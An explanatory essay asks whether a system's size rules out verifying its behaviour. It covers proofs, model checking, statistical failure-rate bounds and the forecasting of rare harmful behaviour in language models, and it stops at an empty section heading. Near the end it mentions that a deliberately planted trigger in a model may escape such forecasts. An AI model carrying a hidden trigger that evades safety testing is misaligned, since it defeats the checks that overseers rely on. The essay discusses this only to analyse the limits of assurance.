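# Does a System's Size Mean That Its Behaviour Cannot Be Verified?

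## What it means to verify a system, and what "size" measures

Software verification is the branch of computer science concerned with showing that a program does what it should. Researchers laid its foundations in the late 1960s, when faster computers had made much longer programs possible, and engineers now use it on circuits, communication protocols and safety-critical software. For much of that time, people have argued that some systems are too large to verify. The argument was once about missile-defence software and scientific simulations, but today it is more often about AI models with billions of adjustable numbers. Whether it succeeds depends on what "verify", "large" and "cannot" mean, since each has several meanings.

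### Systems and specifications

A system is anything that turns inputs into outputs by a definite procedure, such as a program, a circuit, a trained AI model, or a product that combines them. Its behaviour is the outputs it would give to every input it could receive, including the many that nobody will ever send. Most systems have state, which is the stored information that can affect their later outputs, such as the balance of a bank account or the conversation so far in a chatbot. A specification is a precise statement of what the system must or must not do, and verification means establishing that the system meets it.

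*A Pyramid Of (Formal) Software Verification* (Brain and Polgreen, 2024) defines verification precisely. A trace is the sequence of states that a program passes through in one run. A program corresponds to the set of all its possible traces, and a specification to the set of all traces that have the required property. Verifying the program means showing that its set lies inside the specification's set. This doesn't require listing every trace, which nobody does for a realistic program. We know that every multiple of 6 is a multiple of 3, for example, without listing the infinitely many multiples of either. Much of the dispute about size is about when this kind of reasoning is possible.

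Pezzè and Young (2008), in *A Framework for Test and Analysis*, give the example of a very small Java program that adds two integers. Java stores each of these integers in 32 binary digits (bits), which gives a range from about −2.1 billion to 2.1 billion, and a sum that passes one end of the range wraps round to the other. Two billion plus two billion comes out as −294,967,296. The program is therefore wrong if the specification is "return the true sum", but right for every pair of integers if it is "return the sum, wrapping round at 32 bits". Pezzè and Young distinguish verification from validation, which means checking whether the system meets its users' real needs. A bank could verify the program against the wrap-around specification, but the program would still not meet its customers' need for correct balances.

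Assurance is broader than verification. It is justified confidence in a system's behaviour, based on any mix of evidence, such as proofs, tests, a record of service, or a barrier that stops bad outputs from doing harm. An unverified system can still have a good deal of assurance. In *A Direct Path To Dependable Software*, Jackson argues that developers should produce evidence about the software itself, whereas the usual case for dependability rests on how closely they followed approved practices.

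### Three results that go by one name

People say that they have "verified" a system when they have reached any of three quite different results.

One way to verify a program is to prove that it meets its specification for every input. The proof for the adding program is short because the program consists of a single instruction. The definition of Java fixes what that instruction does to any two integers, so the wrap-around specification holds for all of them. One more line of reasoning shows that the answer is also the true sum whenever both numbers lie between minus one billion and one billion. Neither proof requires running the program. Pezzè and Young reserve "correctness" for programs that are consistent with their specification "always and in all circumstances", and say that software almost never achieves this for a non-trivial specification.

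Another is a statistical bound on the failure rate, which is the probability that an input drawn from the operational profile (the distribution of inputs the system will receive in use) makes the system violate its specification. The adding program fails to return the true sum for exactly one pair in four if all pairs of 32-bit integers are equally likely, but it never fails if the inputs are supermarket prices in cents. A statement such as "with 95% confidence, fewer than one call in ten thousand fails" is therefore meaningless unless the operational profile is specified.

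The remaining result is a mechanistic explanation, an account of how the internal parts produce the behaviour. The computer adds column by column from the right and carries, but the leftmost of the 32 columns records the sign, so when a positive sum is too large, a carry into that column makes the answer negative. An engineer who knows this can work out which pairs to worry about. The explanation becomes a proof, and so a guarantee, only when someone states it precisely enough to derive the specification from it.

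Researchers pursue all three for large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) uses the mathematics of simple abstract machines to study what a given design can and cannot do. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) takes the statistical approach. *Aligning AI Through Internal Understanding* (2025) argues for explanation and lists scalability as one of the obstacles. Size might prevent one of these results but not another, so anyone who says that nobody can verify a model has to specify which result is missing.

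The three also require different access to the system. Black-box testing uses only a system's outputs on chosen inputs, which is enough for a statistical bound. White-box analysis examines the code, weights or internal states, and both the proof and the explanation above relied on it. The computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra (1970), in *Notes on Structured Programming*, argued that with a black box, one can only test a sample. He wrote that how far anyone can establish a program's correctness "depends critically upon its internal structure".

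An AI model's internal structure is a neural network, a long calculation built from simple units, or neurons. Each unit takes in some numbers, multiplies each by a weight and adds up the products. In a common design, it then passes on the total if that is positive and zero otherwise. For example, if a unit has weights 0.5 and −1, inputs of 4 and 1 give 2 − 1 = 1, so it passes on 1. Inputs of 1 and 4 give 0.5 − 4 = −3.5, so it passes on 0, and engineers say that the unit is off. Training adjusts the weights, which are the model's parameters. Anyone with the model's file has white-box access and can read every parameter, but the numbers have no labels. Worden (2026), in *AI and World Models*, describes what they find as a vast catalogue of facts, such as that the weight from unit 3478241 to unit 985635 is 0.95423.

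### What "size" counts

Dijkstra distinguished the size of a computation, meaning the information and operations it involves, from the length of the program's text. At least five quantities are now called size. Lines of code measure the length of the text, and the number of parameters is roughly the equivalent for a neural network. Path complexity is the number of different routes that execution can take through a program, and every two-way branch can double it. The number of possible states depends on memory. Brain and Polgreen calculate that a processor with 640 kilobytes of memory, a tiny amount today, can be in up to 2<sup>5,242,880</sup> states. The fifth quantity is the number of possible inputs.

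Small changes to the adding program are enough to pull these quantities apart.

| Program | Length | Paths | States kept between calls | Possible inputs per call |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adds two 32-bit integers | 1 line | 1 | 1 | 2<sup>64</sup> |
| Adds two 8-bit integers | 1 line | 1 | 1 | 65,536 |
| Looks up the sum of two 8-bit integers in a stored table | 65,536 entries | 1 | 1 | 65,536 |
| Adds two 32-bit integers to a running 32-bit total and returns the total | 2 lines | 1 | 2<sup>32</sup> | 2<sup>64</sup> |
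| Adds two 32-bit integers and counts the 1s in the binary answer, with one "if" for each bit | about 35 lines | 2<sup>32</sup> | 1 | 2<sup>64</sup> |

The 8-bit adder and the lookup table behave identically on every input, though the table's text is tens of thousands of times as long. The 32-bit adder has one line and one path, yet testing all its inputs at a billion a second would take about 585 years. (Pezzè and Young give 30,000 years because they round 2<sup>64</sup> up to 10<sup>21</sup>, but 2<sup>64</sup> is nearer 1.8 × 10<sup>19</sup>.) A single neuron with both weights set to 1 adds two positive numbers, and an engineer could attach a million more neurons to it through weights of zero without changing any output. A high parameter count therefore allows complicated behaviour but does not show that a system behaves in complicated ways.

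Worden imagines a multiplier that works from a huge stored table of products whose origin nobody knows. If it passes 120 tests, its owner has learned about 120 entries and nothing about the rest. People trust an ordinary multiplier because they have a theory of how it works that covers every pair of numbers at once. Worden concludes that large neural networks are unsafe, since a theory of one would have to list billions of weights. But both multipliers must handle the same number of cases, and they differ in whether those cases share a structure that someone can reason about. Finding out whether a trained network has such a structure requires investigating the network, and counting its weights is not enough.

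### The argument from size

In its general form the argument runs as follows.

1. The system is large: it has some number N of inputs, paths, states or parameters, and N is enormous.
2. To verify the system, someone must examine all N of these one by one, or at least do an amount of work that grows in step with N.
3. Nobody can do that much work.
4. Therefore nobody can verify the system.

Versions of the argument from size go back forty years. In *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems*, the software engineer David Parnas (1985) argued that nobody could trust the programs for a planned American missile shield, because software has so many states and lacks repetitive structure. In *Software Intensive Science*, Symons and Horner (2014) counted the paths through programs and concluded that, in general, nobody can characterise the errors in a program longer than about 300 lines. In *AI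 Is Too Unpredictable to Behave According to Human Goals*, the philosopher Marcus Arvan (2025) based his argument on the scale of language models and the endless variety of situations they may meet. In *The Alignment Trap*, Yao (2025) argued from how hard it is, in the worst case, to check systems that can represent very many behaviours.

Premises 1 and 3 are seldom in doubt, so the argument depends mainly on premise 2, which says that the work must grow with the count. Brain and Polgreen give a counterexample for paths, in which the specification requires only that the program eventually stops. A program with no loops, and no procedures that call themselves, always stops, so a tool can verify it by reading the text once to confirm that it contains neither. With a hundred two-way branches in a row, the program may have 2<sup>100</sup> paths, but one reading is still enough. Harder specifications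 may bring premise 2 closer to the truth, but the premise needs a defence for each kind of specification and each thing that N might count. N must also count the same thing throughout the argument. If N starts as a model's trillion parameters, the number of possible inputs can't be used to support premise 2, because even a one-line adder has an unmanageable number of inputs.

Writers also draw conclusions of different strength. Let V(m, s) mean that method m settles whether system s meets its specification. The argument may then support any of these:

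- Nobody can verify any system this large: V(m, s) is false for every m and every s.
- Some systems this large are beyond everybody: there is an s for which V(m, s) is false whatever the m.
- No single method verifies all systems this large: for every m there is some s for which V(m, s) is false.

The weakest of these claims is easily mistaken for a stronger one. Even if every key fails to open some lock, every lock may still have a key. Brain and Polgreen report that no tool can take any program and any specification and always answer automatically, in finite time, with no missed bugs and no false alarms. But for any particular program and specification, they write, some tool gives the answer, even if it only prints a verdict its maker worked out by hand. Pezzè and Young likewise say the theory guarantees only that each technique fails at least once, not that it usually fails, though they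 add that failure is common in practice. The conclusion in the title of Symons and Horner (2019), *Why there is no general solution to the problem of software verification*, is also about methods that must work in every case, and it leaves open whether any given program can be verified.

"Cannot" also has three senses. Verification may be impossible in principle, so that no procedure would succeed with any amount of time and memory. It may be impractical, because a procedure exists but needs more time or memory than anyone has. Or it may only be that nobody has done it yet. Franco and Gershenson (2026), in *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified*, prove that no algorithm can predict in general whether an AI agent made of a language model coupled to a general-purpose computer will run a program equivalent to some dangerous one. With finite limits on the agent's context, values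 and running time, the problem becomes solvable in principle but can still be impractical. It is PSPACE-complete, which means that every known method takes impractically long on some instances. Agarwal (2026), in *No Certificate for Alignment*, similarly claims impossibility only for input domains that are open-ended or unbounded.

When Parnas resigned from the missile-defence panel in 1985, *Science* quoted the computer scientist Anthony Ralston as seeing no valid prospect of 10 million or 100 million correct lines of code in any foreseeable future. *Statement on SDI*, an unsigned reply from August 1985, objected that no principle of computer science rules out 10 million correct lines, or any other number. Ralston had made a forecast, and the reply denied that the task was impossible in principle, so both could have been right. The reply also cited the success of AT&T's telephone switching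 program, which had nearly 50 million lines. The program's good service on the calls people actually made gives some assurance about failures in use, but it falls well short of proving that all the lines were correct.

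## Too many inputs and paths to test one by one

The argument from size is strongest against testing, because each test runs a program on one input and so follows one path. The philosopher John Symons and his co-author Jack Horner have worked out in the most detail what would follow if assurance meant testing every path. In 2014 they asked whether anyone could know where, and how often, the programs that scientists use for simulations go wrong.

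### How fast paths multiply

A two-way branch is an instruction such as "if the mass is below 10 units, skip to line 100; otherwise carry on". Symons and Horner estimate that ordinary programs have about one branch in every ten lines. Each branch can double the number of paths, so a program of M lines with a branch every N lines has up to 2<sup>M/N</sup> paths.

A thousand-line program with a two-way branch every ten lines has 2<sup>100</sup> paths, or about 10<sup>30</sup>. Testing them all at one path a second would take trillions of times the age of the universe. Symons and Horner put the practical limit near 300 lines, because a scientific project might spend five to ten years on testing and a 300-line program has "roughly 10<sup>8</sup>" paths. Their formula gives 2<sup>30</sup>, which is about 10<sup>9</sup> and would take 34 years. The error barely changes the limit, because every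 ten extra lines double the number of paths, and ten years is still enough to test a program of 280 lines. Even at a billion tests a second, the ten-year limit rises only to about 580 lines.

Symons and Horner returned to the argument in 2019, calling this growth the "path-complexity catastrophe" and considering whether automation could avert it. Even if each test took only as long as light takes to travel one metre, about three billionths of a second, testing the thousand-line program would take tens of thousands of lifetimes of the universe. Running tests on many computers at once helps with some programs, but nobody can split up a single run of a climate simulator in which each step depends on the ones before. Collecting the results in one place also takes time.

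The formula gives a ceiling for programs without loops, and the true number may be far lower. If all hundred branches depend on whether the same unchanging number is positive, only two paths can occur. More seriously, testing a path once doesn't show how the program behaves for every input that follows it. A single test covers the only path through the program that adds two 32-bit integers, but a test of 2 + 2 would not reveal that larger sums wrap round. Symons and Horner's *Software Error as a Limit to Inquiry for Finite Agents* (2017) maintains that inputs matter only when they affect the path, but the adding program is a counterexample. Testing every path is therefore too much work for most programs, and for many it would not be enough to verify their behaviour.

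Symons and Horner rely on a further premise to argue that the paths have to be tested one by one, because the arithmetic alone doesn't show this. They hold that sampling statistics are unreliable for software, and that the only other known "effective method" is to test every path. An effective method here is a finite list of exact instructions that always finishes and always gives the right answer. Their premise is a version of premise 2 in the argument from size, and it soon drew an objection.

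### Angius's objection

In *Computational idealizations in software intensive science* (2014), the philosopher Nicola Angius accepted much of the argument but denied both that software lacks effective methods and that the difficulty is special to software. Nobody can test every path of a program, but physicists can study laws of nature even though they can't observe every instance of them.

*Reply to Angius and Primiero on Software Intensive Science* (Horner and Symons, 2014) says that Angius offered two effective methods, static analysis and model checking, as counterexamples. A static analysis tool examines a program's text without running it, for instance to find places where the program uses a value before setting it. A model checking tool works from a model that lists the system's possible states and the steps between them. It searches the model for any run that violates the specification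 and, if there is one, prints the steps that lead to the violation.

Horner and Symons agreed that static analysis and model checking are effective within their domains, but replied that static analysers can't account for values that emerge only when the program runs, and that model checking is effective for models of software rather than the software itself. In their 2017 paper, Symons and Horner concluded that checking a model that reproduces all of a program's branching is no easier than checking the program, because the model has at least as many paths. They added that the tools avoid this problem only for programs written in a restricted part of a programming language.

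The work of verifying a program need not depend on how many paths it has. Suppose a program starts with a total of 0 and passes through a hundred branches, each of which adds either 1 or 2. It has 2<sup>100</sup> paths. After k branches, though, the total must lie between k and 2k, which leaves only k + 1 possibilities. Counting every stage from 0 to 100, the program has just 5,151 combinations of position and total. What it does next depends only on that combination, not on the route that led there, so a model checker needs to visit each one only once to verify that the total never exceeds 200 on any path. Clarke, Emerson and Sifakis (2009) state in their Turing Award lecture, *Model Checking*, that for one widely used specification language, the work grows in proportion to the size of the model times the length of the specification.

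Now suppose the program also records which way it went at every branch. It then has about 10<sup>30</sup> states at the end instead of 101, which is too many to visit. An engineer can avoid this problem by leaving the record out of the model. Clarke and colleagues give a theorem that covers such cases. Roughly, if every step the program can take has a matching step in the model, then any property that holds on all runs of the model also holds on all runs of the program. A property verified by checking the model's 5,151 states therefore holds for the program too.

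A violation found in a simplified model may be a false alarm, because the model may allow runs that the program can't perform. Tools therefore check whether the real program can produce the violation. If it can't, they add the missing detail to the model and start again. Microsoft's SLAM project used this loop to check software.

Horner and Symons's reply is still partly right, since the theorem helps only if the model matches the system. Clarke and colleagues describe achieving this match as fairly straightforward for hardware, where tools can generate an exact model from the circuit's description. It is harder for software, because someone must first define precisely what every instruction in a language such as C or Java does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Philosophy of Computer Science*, which Angius co-wrote, treats such a model as a hypothesis about the program, to be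 tested against the program's actual runs. But this difficulty doesn't come from size. Even the proof about the one-line adding program depends on the definition of Java, and would not apply to a computer that departed from that definition.

In their 2019 paper, Symons and Horner list five things they want from a verification method, including that the resources it needs should grow less than exponentially with the size of the system. They accept that model checking has all five for at least some software, and they report that model checkers have verified circuits with at least 10<sup>50</sup> states. But they conclude that every approach they considered is practical only for small systems, with nominally fewer than ten two-way branches. Ten branches give 1,024 paths, which a tester could get through in 17 minutes at one path a second. The limit is too low even for testing, and it is inconsistent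 with what they report about model checking.

### A proof that covers 2<sup>128</sup> cases

A program can have more possible inputs than paths, as the adding program shows. A circuit that adds two 64-bit numbers has 2<sup>128</sup> possible pairs of inputs, and testing them all at a billion a second would take about 10<sup>22</sup> years.

A simple design for such a circuit has 64 identical units, one for each column. Each unit receives one bit from each number and a carry from the column to its right, so it has only eight possible combinations of inputs. It produces one bit of the answer and a carry for the column to its left.

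| First bit | Second bit | Carry in | Total | Answer bit | Carry out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 1 |

In every row, the total equals the answer bit plus twice the carry out. The rest of the proof is an induction, which shows that a statement holds at the start and that it stays true from each column to the next. Let A<sub>k</sub> and B<sub>k</sub> be the numbers formed by the last k bits of the two inputs, let S<sub>k</sub> be the number formed by the last k bits of the answer, and let c<sub>k</sub> be the carry out of those k columns. The statement is

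A<sub>k</sub> + B<sub>k</sub> = S<sub>k</sub> + 2<sup>k</sup>c<sub>k</sub>.

Before any column has done its work, k is 0 and both sides are 0. Now suppose the statement holds for the last k columns, and let the next column receive bits a and b and produce answer bit s. These new bits are worth 2<sup>k</sup> each, so

A<sub>k+1</sub> + B<sub>k+1</sub> = S<sub>k</sub> + 2<sup>k</sup>(a + b + c<sub>k</sub>).

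The table shows that a + b + c<sub>k</sub> equals s + 2c<sub>k+1</sub>. Putting that in gives

A<sub>k+1</sub> + B<sub>k+1</sub> = S<sub>k</sub> + 2<sup>k</sup>s + 2<sup>k+1</sup>c<sub>k+1</sub> = S<sub>k+1</sub> + 2<sup>k+1</sup>c<sub>k+1</sub>,

which is the same statement for k + 1 columns. It therefore holds for all 64, and the 64 answer bits together with the last carry give the exact sum of any two inputs.

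A 128-bit adder has 2<sup>256</sup> pairs of inputs, but its proof is the same length as the proof for a 64-bit adder. Even if a manufacturer had built each of the 64 units in the smaller adder differently, an engineer could check them all in 8 × 64 = 512 cases. The proof is short because the columns affect each other only through the carry, a single bit. Someone using only black-box testing could not know this, which is why Dijkstra insisted on looking inside.

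However, somebody had to think of the equation about the carry. One of Symons and Horner's five requirements is that a method should not depend on inspiration, but proofs written by hand often do.

### Many states in one formula

Model checkers don't need the inspiration, but the early ones had trouble with large numbers of states. A system of n components with m states each can have m<sup>n</sup> states overall, and a counter with n bits has 2<sup>n</sup>. Researchers call this growth the state explosion problem. The first tools kept a table with an entry for each state, and *Symbolic Model Checking* (Burch, Clarke and colleagues, 1992) puts their limit at about 10<sup>8</sup> states.

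Burch and colleagues replaced the table with a formula. The formula "the first bit is 1" picks out half of a system's states, and it is the same length whether the system has eight states or 10<sup>30</sup>. To store and combine formulas, they used binary decision diagrams, which the computer scientist Randal Bryant had developed in the 1980s. Each diagram is a flow chart of yes-or-no questions about individual bits, always asked in the same order. One of their examples is the formula "(a and b) or (c and d)". Four bits have sixteen combinations of values, but the chart needs only four questions. It starts with a. If a is 1, the next question is about b, and if b is also 1, the formula is true. In every other case the answer depends only on c and d, so those routes all lead to the same question about c. With fifty such pairs instead of two, a hundred questions cover 2<sup>100</sup> combinations.

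To check a system, the tool starts with a diagram of the system's initial states. From this it computes a diagram of all the states the system can reach in at most one step, then at most two, and so on until the diagram stops changing. The final diagram represents every reachable state, and the tool can search it for any that the specification forbids. For a fixed order of questions, each set of states has only one possible diagram, so the tool can detect at once whether a step has added any new states.

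Burch and colleagues tried the method on simplified versions of a processor's pipeline, which reads numbers from four registers, combines them and writes back the result. With 12 bits in each register, the pipeline had about 1.5 × 10<sup>29</sup> reachable states. For an 8-bit version with one simple operation, the diagram of possible steps had 42,000 questions, and verification took about 22 minutes on a desktop workstation of the time. The number of states grew exponentially with the width of the registers, but the diagram grew only linearly. They traced this to the order of the questions, which kept all the bits of one column together. Only the carry and a fixed number of control signals passed from one column to the next. This limited connection between columns also makes the adder easy to prove correct, but here nobody had to write down an equation to take advantage of it.

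The subtitle of the 1992 paper is "10<sup>20</sup> States and Beyond", and Clarke and colleagues report that later refinements raised the number of states past 10<sup>120</sup>. Another method, bounded model checking, avoids these diagrams. The tool writes a single formula that is true only if the system can violate its specification within some number of steps, and passes it to a general-purpose solver. Clarke and colleagues describe a circuit with 9,510 one-bit memory cells, enough for more than 10<sup>2,800</sup> combinations of values. The formula had four million variables, and the solver took 69 seconds to find a fault whose shortest example was 37 steps long. When the solver finds nothing, however, it has ruled out only violations within the chosen number of steps, and ruling out later ones requires a further argument.

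### When the cases can't be grouped

Diagrams can also grow too large. If we ask about the first bit of all fifty pairs before the second bit of any, the chart needs a separate continuation for each combination of first bits, because each leaves different second bits to ask about. The chart then contains more than 10<sup>15</sup> questions instead of a hundred. A better order solves this problem, but some formulas have no good order. Mathematicians have proved that the diagram for the middle bit of the product of two numbers grows exponentially whatever the order. Burch and colleagues warned that their pipeline would have become unmanageable if it had included multiplication, because the amount of information passing between columns would no longer have been fixed.

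Clarke and colleagues say that software engineers use model checking less than hardware engineers do, partly because software tends to have a less regular structure and partly because programs often have several parts running at once, each at its own pace. Ten independent actions can occur in 3,628,800 different orders. Here too a tool can group the cases, and it may need to examine only one order because they all give the same result. No such technique works every time. Clarke and colleagues note that state explosion is unavoidable in the worst case, given a standard assumption about computational difficulty.

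When one way of grouping fails, another may succeed. Decision diagrams cannot express the regularity of multiplication compactly, but a circuit that multiplies by repeated addition has a short proof by induction. After the circuit has processed the last k bits of the second number, its running total should be the first number times the number those k bits form. If the next bit is 1, the circuit adds the first number, shifted k places to the left, and otherwise it adds nothing. Either way, the total is then correct for k + 1 bits, provided that the adder is correct.

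Some systems have no regularity. If someone fills a table with 65,536 random numbers, and the specification is a separate list of the correct entries, a checker must look at every entry, since any one could be wrong while the others are right. Premise 2 is true of this system. But the table must store every entry, so the number of cases can't exceed what the memory holds, and a computer can compare 65,536 entries in a moment. Such a table with 2<sup>128</sup> entries would be too large for any computer to check, but nobody could build it.

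The hard cases are short programs that scramble their inputs so thoroughly that nobody knows a shortcut to testing them all. Modern encryption programs do this by design. A typical one takes a message and one of 2<sup>128</sup> secret keys, and its code may be only a few hundred lines long. Suppose the specification is that no key turns one particular message into one particular output. For a good cipher, nobody knows a much faster way to check this than trying the keys one at a time. But if the specification is that decrypting an encrypted message always gives back the original, the proof can be short. Each stage of encryption has a stage of decryption that undoes it, so an engineer can verify the stages one by one, for all 2<sup>128</sup> keys at once.

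## Random testing and the failure rate it can bound

A cipher with 2<sup>128</sup> keys has too many to test them all, but anyone can test 3,000 chosen at random. If none of those turns the chosen message into the unwanted output, another key still might, but such keys can't be common. We can calculate an upper limit on how common they could be, and the calculation is the same for a cipher, a payroll program or a language model.

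### The zero-failure bound

If a system's failure rate is p, a test on one input from the operational profile passes with probability 1 − p, and n independent tests all pass with probability (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>. At a failure rate of 1 in 1,000, 100 tests would all pass about 90% of the time, so 100 passes are little evidence that the rate is lower. But 3,000 tests would all pass only about 5% of the time, so a tester who sees 3,000 passes can rule out a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 or more with 95% confidence.

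In general, a tester who accepts a risk α of being misled needs

(1 − p)<sup>n</sup> ≤ α.

Taking logarithms, and using the fact that −ln(1 − p) is very close to p when p is small, this becomes

n ≥ ln(1/α) / p.

For 95% confidence, α is 0.05 and ln(1/α) is about 3, so the tester needs about 3/p clean tests. For 99% confidence, the tester needs about 4.6/p.

| Failure rate to rule out | Clean tests for 95% confidence | Clean tests for 99% confidence | Time for 99% at 10,240 tests a second |
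|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 4,600 | half a second |
| 1 in a million | 3 million | 4.6 million | 7.5 minutes |
| 1 in a billion | 3 billion | 4.6 billion | 5 days |

The speed in the last column is realistic for small control programs. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, describes an automated set-up at a British defence laboratory that ran 320 tests a second on each processor core. At that rate, 32 cores would run 10,240 tests a second.

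The inequality does not include the system's size. A 300-line program and a trillion-parameter model both need about 3,000 clean tests to rule out a failure rate of 1 in 1,000. Each test can take more computing on a larger model, but the number of tests needed is the same.

The bound also applies to Worden's example of a table-based multiplier that has passed 120 tests. If the owner chose those tests at random from the multiplications that people will ask for, the owner can be 95% confident that fewer than one request in 40 will get a wrong answer, but can't tell which requests those are. Worden is therefore wrong to claim that the passed tests reveal nothing about the multiplier's other entries.

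### Failure rates and branching code

Symons and Horner distrust sampling because statistical methods require random variables, which they say "as such admit of no conditionality". They conclude that these methods don't apply to programs, because programs are full of "if" instructions.

Two NASA researchers, Butler and Finelli (1993), had already answered this in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They accept that nothing about a program itself is random. It doesn't wear out, and it either meets its specification or doesn't. But its inputs come unpredictably from the outside world, so its errors occur unpredictably too. Ladkin and Littlewood (2015), in *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software*, express this as a function that equals 1 when the program's output on an input d is correct and 0 when it isn't. If d is drawn at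 random, the function's value is a random variable, however many branches the program went through to produce its output. Similarly, a bet that pays one pound if a die shows six, and otherwise nothing, has an "if" in it, but its odds are still easy to calculate.

Three thousand random tests of the thousand-line program cover at most 3,000 of its 2<sup>100</sup> paths, and any number of the others may contain faults. But if all the tests pass, we can be 95% confident that the inputs that lead to a wrong output make up less than a thousandth of the program's use.

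Symons and Horner also argue that sampling would take too long even if the statistics applied. They give the necessary number of tests as a<sup>D</sup>, where D is the number of paths and a is 100 for 90% confidence. A program with 10<sup>8</sup> paths would need 100<sup>100,000,000</sup> tests. However, their formula is for testing whether errors follow a bell curve across all the paths, with each path as a separate dimension. A failure rate is a single number, so D is 1, and the formula gives 100 tests. They add that a tester would have to compare every member of the sample with every other to confirm that it was random, but whether a sample is random depends on how the tester drew it.

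They are right that a failure rate leaves a lot unknown, including where a program's errors lie. Their example is the software that controls a car's airbags, which nobody needs to test for speeds above 300 miles an hour. Tests drawn from ordinary driving can bound its failure rate on the road, but they don't show how it would behave at those speeds.

### One failure in a billion

Some systems need a failure rate far below 1 in 1,000. Butler and Finelli considered a typical requirement for aircraft control of a failure probability of 10<sup>−9</sup> over a ten-hour flight. Flight control software takes in about ten inputs a second, or 360,000 during the flight, so its failure rate per input must be below 2.8 × 10<sup>−15</sup>.

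A system that only just met this requirement would fail on average once in 10<sup>10</sup> hours, or more than a million years. Testers who ran ten copies at once would wait about 114,000 years on average for the first failure. With 10,000 copies they would wait 114 years, but Butler and Finelli remark that such systems are so expensive that testers can rarely afford more than ten. By the zero-failure bound, 95% confidence that the system meets the requirement takes three times as much testing, or about 340 years with 10,000 copies and no failures.

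The test takes so long because the requirement is strict and the inputs arrive quickly. Butler and Finelli give the expected time to the first failure as

(time to test one input) × (inputs per flight) / (allowed failure probability per flight).

If each test takes a tenth of a second, a system that receives ten inputs a second needs 1.14 million years of testing, while one that receives a single input a day needs 1.3 years. A longer program needs more testing time only to the extent that it takes longer to run.

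They then examined two ways of avoiding the wait. The first was to track how a program improves as programmers repair it, and to project the trend. In one experiment the probability of failure per input fell from 0.98 after the first repair to 0.0008 after the sixth. A straight line fitted to the logarithms of these figures reaches the target after 23 repairs. By then the remaining faults are so rare that finding the last one alone would take about 340,000 years. For six programs the corresponding times ranged from 45,000 to 680,000 years.

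The second was to have separate teams write three versions of the program and use the majority output. If each version fails once in a million runs, and the failures are independent, then two or more fail together only about three times in 10<sup>12</sup> runs. At one run a second, that is about 10<sup>−8</sup> joint failures an hour. If the failures are not independent, the rate could be anywhere from zero to 10<sup>−2</sup> an hour. John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested the independence assumption by running 27 versions of one program on a million inputs, and found far more joint failures than it predicts. A longer experiment could not settle the matter for very reliable systems, because versions that fail together once in ten million hours would most likely show no joint failure in a century of testing.

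Butler and Finelli concluded that engineers must either accept a weaker requirement or give up trying to establish the strict one by experiment. This limit on verification applies to short programs as much as to long ones.

### What earlier evidence can add

Ladkin and Littlewood explain 95% confidence as a better than 19-in-20 chance that the software meets its target. Strictly, it means that a system that missed the target would have had a 95% chance of failing at least one test. To calculate the probability that a particular system meets its target, an assessor needs a starting belief about its reliability, which can then be updated with the test results using Bayes's theorem.

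Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini used this approach in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993). If an assessor starts by treating every failure rate from 0 to 1 as equally likely, then after the system passes n tests, the probability that it will pass the next n is (n + 1)/(2n + 1), or just over a half. Littlewood and Strigini reached the same result for time in service: a system that has run for a year without failing has about an even chance of running for another year without failing. To be confident in a one-in-a-billion failure rate after a feasible amount of testing, an assessor must have been nearly confident of it beforehand.

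Later researchers therefore asked how little an assessor has to believe in advance. Ladkin and Littlewood point to work in which Strigini and Andrey Povyakalo (2013) combined test results with evidence that a program may have no faults at all. For example, suppose a proof or a very careful review justifies a 90% belief that the failure rate is exactly zero, and the assessor knows nothing about the other 10%. To be safe, the assessor assigns that 10% to whatever failure rate makes the forecast worst. This rate is neither high nor very low, because a high rate would probably have caused failures during testing and a very low one would cause few failures later.

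Suppose earlier evidence gives a 90% chance that the system will never fail, and let x be the probability that a faulty system passes n tests. The probability of passing n tests and then failing at least one of the next n is 0.1x(1 − x), and the probability of passing the first n is 0.9 + 0.1x. Dividing the first by the second gives the risk of failure in the next n tests, which is at most about 2.6%, when x is about 0.49. A system that has passed n tests therefore has at least a 97.4% chance of passing the next n, whereas an assessor with no earlier evidence could claim only about 50%. It also has at least a 90% chance of never failing, a claim that no amount of testing could support on its own.

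All of this depends on where the 90% came from. For a program, it might come from a proof, and the effort a proof takes may well depend on the program's length. Such a belief isn't justified for today's language models, whatever their size, because testers have already seen them fail.

### Forecasting behaviour that no test has shown

The zero-failure bound treats every pass alike, but some passes are closer to failure than others. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next piece of text, so a tester can often calculate how likely the model was to give a harmful answer even when it gave a harmless one.

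In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Erik Jones and colleagues (2025) use these near misses to predict what will happen when a model answers many more queries than its testers tried. They estimate the probability p that the model shows the unwanted behaviour on each query, and give the query a score of −ln(−ln p). They found that, among the riskiest queries in the sample, the logarithm of the fraction of queries above a given score falls roughly along a straight line, which they could extend to scores beyond those in the sample.

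Suppose one query in 100 has at least a 10<sup>−8</sup> chance of producing the behaviour, and one in 1,000 has at least a 10<sup>−6</sup> chance. The exponent has shrunk by a quarter, from 8 to 6. If the trend follows a straight line, it shrinks by another quarter each time the queries become ten times rarer. One query in 10,000 should then have a chance of at least 10<sup>−4.5</sup>, and one in a million a chance of about 10<sup>−2.5</sup>, or 0.3%. A developer could learn from a thousand queries that the behaviour will probably appear once millions of people use the model.

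Jones and colleagues forecast behaviours such as helping with dangerous chemical synthesis, for up to a thousand times as many queries as they had sampled. Butler and Finelli's warning about projecting trends still applies beyond the range that has been checked. A deliberately planted trigger, for instance, need not follow the trend. But the number of queries needed for forecasting, too, depends on how rare the behaviour is and how regular the trend is, not on the number of parameters. Other researchers try to estimate the probabilities of such behaviours from a model's weights.

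### Where tests and use come apart

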